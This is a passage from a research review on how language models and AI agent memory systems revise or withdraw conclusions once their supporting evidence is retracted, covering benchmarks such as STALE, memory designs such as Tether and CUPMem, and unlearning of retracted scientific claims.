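Yang and Jia then steered the belief directly by changing the activations at the last token of the answer. Pushing them towards "incorrect" made the models take back more than 70% of all answers, and pushing them towards "correct" reduced this to almost none. Steering did not make the models better at judging which answers were wrong. With "is" added, about half of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B took back under steering were correct. Fine-tuning was more selective. It raised the retraction rate for wrong birthplace answers to 84.5%, and 78% of the answers the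 model took back were wrong.

Later tests include larger models, although none as recent as the leading ones of late 2026. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked it to check the work. They then repeated the same claim as if it came from a user, a tool or a stored memory. Claude Sonnet 4 explicitly rejected the claim in 53% of cases when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in 93% when a user seemed to have made it. GPT-4o did so in 40% and 90% of cases. Each rate comes from only 30 problems, and repeating the claim also draws attention to it. The rates also exclude silent corrections, in which a model ignores the false step and reaches the right answer anyway.

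Language models can evidently correct themselves more often than they do. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that adding the word "Wait" after a mistake removed most of the models' blindness to their own errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that every model it tested spontaneously corrected some planted errors.

How readily a model admits failure may also depend heavily on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. These models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Yang and Jia's low figures may therefore reflect how three particular models were trained as much as how language models behave in general.

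Some evidence suggests that a model stores more than its answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found a signal in the activations just after an answer that predicts whether the model will detect an error in it and whether it can correct that error. A model could use such a signal to identify an unreliable answer, but the signal would not identify the premises the answer rests on, which the model needs in order to withdraw support for a belief.

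### Worsening and improving patients

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. A model estimated each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours, then estimated it again as new measurements came in.

One experiment, run only on Qwen3-8B, kept the model's earlier risk estimate fixed and altered the new breathing measurements to show the patient getting worse or better by matched amounts. The last column adjusts for how far the estimate could move in each direction. A risk of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20, so a rise of 40 points and a fall of 10 each count as half of the possible change. A positive number means that the model responded more to worsening than to improvement.

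| Strength of the evidence | Worsening | Improving | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 points | −11.7 points | −0.030 |
| Moderate | +30.9 points | −18.7 points | +0.061 |
| Strong | +45.2 points | −25.6 points | +0.158 |

After the adjustment, bad news moved the estimates more than good news did at the moderate and strong levels, but slightly less at the subtle level.

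The adjustment isn't neutral, because even an ideal reasoner would use different shares of the available room for equally strong evidence in each direction. Starting from a risk of 20%, evidence that multiplies the odds by four raises the risk to 50%, which covers 38% of the distance to 100%. Evidence that divides the odds by four lowers the risk to 6%, which covers 71% of the distance to 0%. The measure therefore makes good news look more influential at low risks. Yet for strong evidence, Zeng and Zhang found the largest asymmetry towards bad news, 0.324, among the patients with the lowest earlier estimates, so the scale is unlikely to have produced it there. The experiment also assumes that a drop in oxygen and a rise of the same size are equally strong evidence, which may not be true. The model was also barely better than chance at predicting which patients would need a ventilator.

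In another experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the measurements fixed and changed only the earlier estimate they gave the model. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points. The earlier estimate should have added little information, because every assessment took place within a day of admission and the model could still see a summary of the past 24 hours' measurements. Warning the model that the earlier estimate might be wrong or outdated reduced this effect by only 1.3 points and made the predictions slightly less accurate. The model was not told what evidence the earlier estimate was based on. Similarly, Li and colleagues told models a coin's chance of heads without giving the evidence behind it.

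The stronger response to bad news is not an asymmetry between adding and removing support. A reading that shows improvement is a new premise, just like one that shows decline, and the earlier readings all stand. Withdrawing a reading is a separate event, and it can be good or bad news too:

| | Add evidence | Withdraw evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk should rise | A new reading shows low oxygen | A normal reading turns out to be another patient's |
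| Risk should fall | A new reading shows normal oxygen | A low reading turns out to come from a loose sensor |

Zeng and Zhang compare the two rows within the first column, whereas answering the question about removal requires comparing the columns. The direction of the first asymmetry may vary between models. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on single forecasts, without updates, and found that 14 leaned towards good outcomes and two towards bad ones.

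An experiment that used only low readings could not distinguish a model that responds less to withdrawals than to additions from one that responds less to good news than to bad news, because adding a low reading is bad news and withdrawing it is good news. Including normal readings would separate the two effects, because withdrawing a normal reading is bad news.

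## Withdrawn information in the memories and weights of AI systems

In the tests so far, the evidence, the change to it and the question usually fit in one conversation. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, may work for months, so a program saves some of what the agent learns and concludes in an external memory. Before each new task, the program retrieves a few of these records and puts them in the model's context. The model may then read a conclusion without its premise, or without any notice that the premise has been withdrawn.

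Widely used memory systems do little to update conclusions that depended on withdrawn information. According to *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), Mem0 overwrites or deletes a record when a new one conflicts with it, and Zep marks outdated relations as invalid one at a time. If a project's deadline moves, Zep can mark the old deadline as invalid, but it doesn't recheck the meetings that depended on it.

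### The cyclist with a broken leg

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants notice when something a user said earlier is out of date. In its main example, a user says he cycles to work every day, then months later mentions that he broke his leg playing basketball. He never says he has stopped cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan his commute around the bike.

The benchmark has 400 scenarios, buried in up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation. In half of them the change is direct, meaning that the old and new statements concern the same thing. A user who lives in Seattle, for example, sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half the change is propagated, as with the leg and the commute, and the assistant has to infer that one fact affects another. Each scenario comes with three questions:

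- **Recognition:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **False premise:** since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Planning:** can you suggest a commute for this week?

The table shows the percentage of correct responses for some of the systems. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that use GPT-4o-mini to answer.

| | Recognition: direct | Recognition: propagated | False premise: direct | False premise: propagated | Planning: direct | Planning: propagated | Overall |
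|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

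Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the models tested, at 55.2%. It came out in February 2026, so its score is weak evidence of how well the leading models at the end of the year would do. Nearly every system did worse on propagated changes than on direct ones.

The very low scores on false premises are harder to interpret. A user who says he rides every day gives the assistant new evidence that he does, so an assistant that believes him isn't clearly wrong. Some of the propagated changes are debatable too. In one example, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by the dry heat, in a boot. The assistant is supposed to infer that the user has left Portland, but the user could be on holiday.

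Every scenario contains a change that makes the old statement outdated, so STALE measures inertia but not over-retraction. An assistant that distrusted everything a user had said more than a month ago could do well on the first two kinds of question.

LightMem retrieved the new information for 67.8% of the planning questions but still gave a wrong answer in 78.6% of those cases. The problem began when LightMem stored this information. It found the outdated record among its three closest matches 60.5% of the time but classified only 3.3% of those records as needing an update.

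When new information arrives, CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, uses a model to find old records that the information might affect, including records about other parts of the user's life, and to mark each one as current, outdated, replaced or unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, although planning remained weak. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) traces CUPMem's planning failures to the step where the model writes its answer. Its method has a model check the premises of each draft against what has changed.

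### An old fact beside a new one

Even a direct replacement can confuse a model that sees both versions. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave two models numbered statements and told them that a later statement replaces an earlier one about the same fact. One statement named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one named Thomas Kyd, so under that rule the correct answer was Kyd.

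For each of 74 questions, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B saw four statements. Both models answered every question correctly when the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. When the outdated fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every error was the outdated answer. Many of the outdated facts were true in the real world and their replacements false, so what the models learned in training may have contributed to the errors as much as the outdated statements did.

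An easy remedy for simple replacements is to keep only the latest value of each fact. *TEPA* (2026) compared memory designs on questions from the same collection. A program that kept only the latest values scored 89.0%, as high as the more elaborate system the study proposes, while one that kept every version scored 58.3%.

However, overwriting loses information about the past. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested a design in which a model rewrites old records in place. It correctly answered only 42% of questions about earlier states, whereas their design, which keeps old records and marks them as superseded, correctly answered all of them. Overwriting also makes reinstatement impossible, and it doesn't handle propagated changes. If a user breaks a leg, the record of how they get to work may be out of date, but news of the injury doesn't supply a new value to overwrite it with.

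### Retracted papers in a knowledge graph

Choudhary studied a memory with several layers of conclusions, using evidence that had really been withdrawn. He had Claude Sonnet build a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them, from 300 abstracts of cancer research papers, 61 of which had later been retracted. The graph had four layers:

- 2,784 claims that the model extracted from the abstracts;
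- 165 merges, each of which treats two names as the same thing;
- 21,373 further relations, which a program derived from the claims and merges using published rules;
- 59 summaries of groups of related items.

A search of this graph can return a summary that is based on a retracted paper but never mentions it. Choudhary ran 300 searches on medical topics and counted a search as contaminated if its first ten results included anything that the surviving papers no longer supported. At first, 32.2% of searches were contaminated. According to Choudhary, the pipelines now in use delete only the directly extracted facts. Doing the same here reduced contamination only to 28.0%.

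He also tried revoking a type of relation, which removes every claim that uses it, whichever paper the claim came from. Deleting the extracted facts made no difference in this case, and 36.8% of searches remained contaminated.

The textbook alternative, recomputation, is to rebuild the graph without the retracted papers. But a language model's output varies from run to run. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items and had no summary in common, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248 items. Comparing an old graph with a new one therefore can't show which differences come from the retractions.

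The second figure is probably smaller because Choudhary's software saves the model's answers and reuses them when the input is identical. If so, saving answers would make rebuilding more informative, as he accepts. The model would still have to generate new answers wherever the retractions had changed its input.

### Asking the model for its reasons

Choudhary has the model write a support record, which he calls a receipt, whenever it creates an item. The record lists the item's alternative support sets, much like one of de Kleer's labels. When a source is withdrawn, a program keeps an item if at least one of its sets contains nothing from that source. The program processes the whole graph in 1 to 21 milliseconds without calling the model again.

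Adding a source needs no such check, because new evidence can't break an existing support set. New evidence can leave a summary incomplete, but Choudhary did not study when to rewrite an incomplete summary.

Choudhary audited the records because they contain the model's own account of its reasons, which may be wrong, whereas de Kleer's program worked out its labels from known rules. For every merge and summary affected by a withdrawal, he removed the withdrawn evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion from the rest. He counted the item as still justified if the model answered yes at least four times, as unjustified if it answered yes at most once, and otherwise as undecided.

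The table compares the records with the audit, leaving out undecided cases. "Wrongly keeps" means the record would keep an item that the audit found unjustified. The other errors are items the record would wrongly delete.

| | Retracted papers: agrees | Retracted papers: wrongly keeps | Revoked relation: agrees | Revoked relation: wrongly keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | 68.4% | 21.1% | 84.6% | 11.5% |
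| Summaries, one record each | 33.3% | 66.7% | 36.4% | 63.6% |
| Summaries, one record per sentence | 100.0% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 4.1% |

The summary records failed because a summary contains several claims. Suppose a summary cites paper A for the claim that a drug slows tumours and paper B for the claim that it raises blood pressure. The model listed A and B as alternatives, although the summary as a whole needs both. If a journal retracts A, the program finds B intact and keeps the entire summary, including the claim about tumours. Kumar and colleagues simulated the same mistake by recording "needs both experiments" as "either experiment is enough".

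When Choudhary asked for support sets that each justified the whole summary, the model listed more than one for only 10 of the 59 summaries, down from 46. No unjustified summary survived, but only because the program deleted practically every summary that a withdrawal touched. When each sentence had its own record, the program could remove the unjustified sentences and keep the rest, which saved 33 of the 35 affected summaries. This also changed the summaries from 181 sentences averaging 16 words to 857 averaging seven.

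The retractions affected only seven summaries, so the first percentages for summaries are rough. In ten further trials, Choudhary withdrew a random tenth of the papers. The original summary records wrongly kept 41.3% of summaries, and the merge records wrongly kept 18.1% of merges, so the merge records were still more reliable.

The next table shows the effect on searches.

| Clean-up method | Contaminated after the retractions | Contaminated after revoking a relation |
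|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 36.8% |
| Delete only the extracted facts | 28.0% | 36.8% |
| Follow all the support records | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Follow them, but delete every affected summary | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The last two methods also kept at least 99.8% of the results that a perfect clean-up would have returned. Deleting everything with any link to the withdrawn evidence removed all contamination, but in this graph that over-retraction caused a small loss of up to 1.6 percentage points of those results.

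Most of the benefit probably comes from simply following dependencies. Almost nine-tenths of the items are relations that a program derived by fixed rules, so their support records are exact. The model's faulty records for 59 summaries could therefore do only limited damage. A memory made up mostly of summaries would depend far more on whether the model reports its reasons correctly.

The results were similar for a graph of US Supreme Court opinions, where contamination fell to zero. When Claude Opus built the medical graph, the original summary records were wrong less often, but they still tended to keep too much.

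### Recording a dependency while it is in view

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, offer an explanation for why agents find it harder to withdraw conclusions than to draw them. An agent usually has the premises in its context when it draws a conclusion, but if a premise later fails, the conclusions that depend on it may be scattered across a memory that the agent can't read all at once.

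In one simulated history, an assistant verifies a software library that relies on a component signed with a digital key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked. Six sessions after that, the user asks the assistant to publish the library. The assistant searches its memory for records about the library and finds "passed verification", but not the news about the key.

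When an agent obtains a verification result, the Tether system saves what that result depends on. Before showing a result to the agent, a program checks the whole memory for failures among those dependencies and marks the result as unsettled if it finds one. The agent can then run the verification again.

With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the items that should have failed because of something they depended on, compared with 62% when it used an otherwise identical memory without these links. Most of its errors without the links were unavoidable, because it had relied on an outdated result and retrieved nothing about the failure. In those cases it published 645 of 657 faulty items. But it also published 199 of 318 when it had retrieved some information about the failure, so the model often failed to trace the consequences even when it had a relevant record.

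Discarding every saved result after any failure was as safe as Tether but required 32% more verifications. Existing memory systems were less safe or required more verifications. With Mem0, the agent published 42% of the affected items. With A-Mem and Graphiti, the software behind Zep, it published about 9%, but only because it verified most items again.

Tether depends on a complete record. When users mentioned a dependency in a different session from the verification, the system missed some links, and the agent published 9.4% or 22.1% of the affected items, depending on which came first. It published one of 370 items whose links were all recorded and 40 of 81 that had a link missing.

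In these histories, an item fails if anything it depends on fails, so no item has alternative support. StateGraph, a related system described in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has a model find dependencies in past conversations by asking whether one statement would still hold if another were no longer valid. When a premise fails, StateGraph, by contrast, gives up a conclusion only if the model finds no other current support for it.

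On 50 test cases, StateGraph wrongly kept 10.8% of the conclusions it should have given up and wrongly gave up 5.2% of those it should have kept. Without the search for alternative support, it wrongly gave up 21.0%. The researchers wrote the cases themselves and did not record how many times they ran each system, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

### When tracking dependencies makes no difference

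PACMI, the system that preserves superseded records, also follows dependencies, but the benefit of doing so is uncertain. On 300 questions, PACMI made three errors, compared with 29 for the strongest competing system. Without the step that follows dependencies, it made 11 errors, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Removing a separate check for false premises in the user's question had a much larger effect, reducing accuracy from 99% to 83%.

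The set-up probably explains this. Each memory held only six old records, and the program retrieved five records per question, nearly always including the news, so the model could work out the consequences itself. Following dependencies made a large difference in Tether, whose histories separated the news from the conclusions it affected. PACMI also received the dependencies from the people who built the test, whereas Tether and StateGraph had to find them.

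*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with an agent that leaves a team and returns after the others have changed the plan. The paper compares its method with two simple policies, restoring all of the agent's old memory and restoring none of it, which correspond to always repeating an answer and always dropping it. The method checks each old item against what happened while the agent was away, and uses a model to judge whether a later event undermines an item without mentioning it.

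In one set of tests with a Qwen model, TRACE kept 96.0% of the information that was still valid and rejected 98.8% of the information that was not. When the agent started with no memory, it kept none of the valid information but gave slightly more correct final answers, 96.4% against 94.3%. The agent evidently didn't need its memory for most of those questions, so a test that scored only final answers would have favoured discarding the memory entirely. TRACE had no consistent advantage when new information explicitly stated what it replaced.

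Later tests of these systems used STALE, though none repeated the original test exactly. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateGraph scored 52.0% and a reimplementation of CUPMem 51.7%, so tracking dependencies hardly helped. Xiong and colleagues turned the propagated scenarios into cases of a returning agent. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% with an ordinary memory and 88.8% with TRACE. In a smaller comparison using the Qwen model, CUPMem scored 80.6% and TRACE 58.9%, but CUPMem processed four times as much text.

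None of these studies measured an agent in everyday use. Some ran memory software that people use, but almost always on conversations written for the test.

| | Systems tested | Material |
|---|---|---|
| STALE | Language models, five existing memory systems and a prototype | Constructed conversations |
| Choudhary | His own pipeline, with an imitation of the usual deletion rule | Real abstracts and retractions, real court opinions |
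| Tether | A new design and three existing memory systems | Simulated histories, plus 24 real security advisories |
| StateGraph | A new design, existing memory systems and a reimplementation of CUPMem | 50 cases written by the researchers |
| PACMI | A new design and imitations of existing ones | 100 constructed cases |
| TRACE | A new design and mostly reimplemented rivals | Adapted benchmarks |

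Choudhary's figure of 28.0% thus describes what the usual deletion rule does to his graph. It is not a measurement of any company's product.

### Claims absorbed in training

A model also holds information in its weights, and no program can search those weights for the claims that came from a particular paper or the conclusions that depend on them. The equivalent of recomputation is to retrain the model without the paper, which is far too expensive to do for every retraction. Unlearning methods try to approximate the result of retraining by adjusting the existing weights.

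In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested such methods on claims from papers in a large public training collection. One of their three sets contains 141 claims from 91 papers that journals retracted after 2024. They wrote several questions about each claim and split the questions into two groups. They trained a model to forget the answers to one group and tested it on both. If the training removes the claim itself, performance should fall on both groups.

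The training minimises

average of log P(correct answer) on the questions to forget + λ × average of −log P(correct answer) on questions to retain,

where λ sets how much the second part counts. The first part makes the correct answers less likely, and the second protects other knowledge. This isn't quite withdrawal. In a true-or-false question, making "true" less likely makes "false" more likely, so the model learns to deny the claim when it should only stop asserting it.

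The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers about claims from retracted papers. "Earlier work" means questions about papers that the retracted ones cite. The model should still answer these questions correctly. The last column shows results on a test of general knowledge. Gradient difference applies the formula directly, and preference optimisation is a variant.

| | Questions used in training | Other questions on the same claims | Earlier work | General knowledge |
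|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, before | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 58.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B, gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 58.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, before | 84.6 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, preference optimisation | 33.1 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 51.1 |

With gradient difference, both models got worse at the questions used in training but could still answer most of the others. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly suppress particular wordings and leave the claim in place, though their results are less uniform than that suggests. When they trained OLMo-3-7B on the second group of questions instead, its score on the first group fell from 87.9% to 54.9%. Preference optimisation made Llama-3-8B worse at both groups, but also lowered its scores by 18 points on earlier work and 14 on general knowledge. Leaving the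 claim in place resembles inertia, while losing other knowledge along with it resembles over-retraction.

Testing a model's answers also can't establish that a claim is gone. *Position* (2026) argues that the influence of training examples can be spread through a model and persist after the model can no longer repeat them. A model may also be able to infer a missing fact from others it retains. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model seems to have forgotten that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it retains the facts that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place.

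To keep a model from inferring an unlearned fact, someone also has to choose which of the remaining facts to remove. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes this as tracing backwards from a fact to the premises that support it, whereas correcting a premise requires tracing forwards to its consequences. Unlearning a fact in this strong sense is equivalent to giving up a conclusion, as described in the logic section, and logic doesn't determine which premises to remove.

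A retraction instead calls for withdrawing one source and keeping whatever other sources still support. The model should continue to accept a claim from a retracted paper if a second, sound study supports it. The benchmark by Paul and colleagues treats every claim from a retracted paper as one to forget, so it can't detect this form of over-retraction.

A model can also restore a retracted claim to an external memory if the claim remains in its weights. After Choudhary's program removes a retracted claim from the graph, the model that maintains the graph may write it back from what it learned in training. His audit would not detect this, because it tests whether the model would still reach the conclusion, and the model might do so without any support from the surviving papers.
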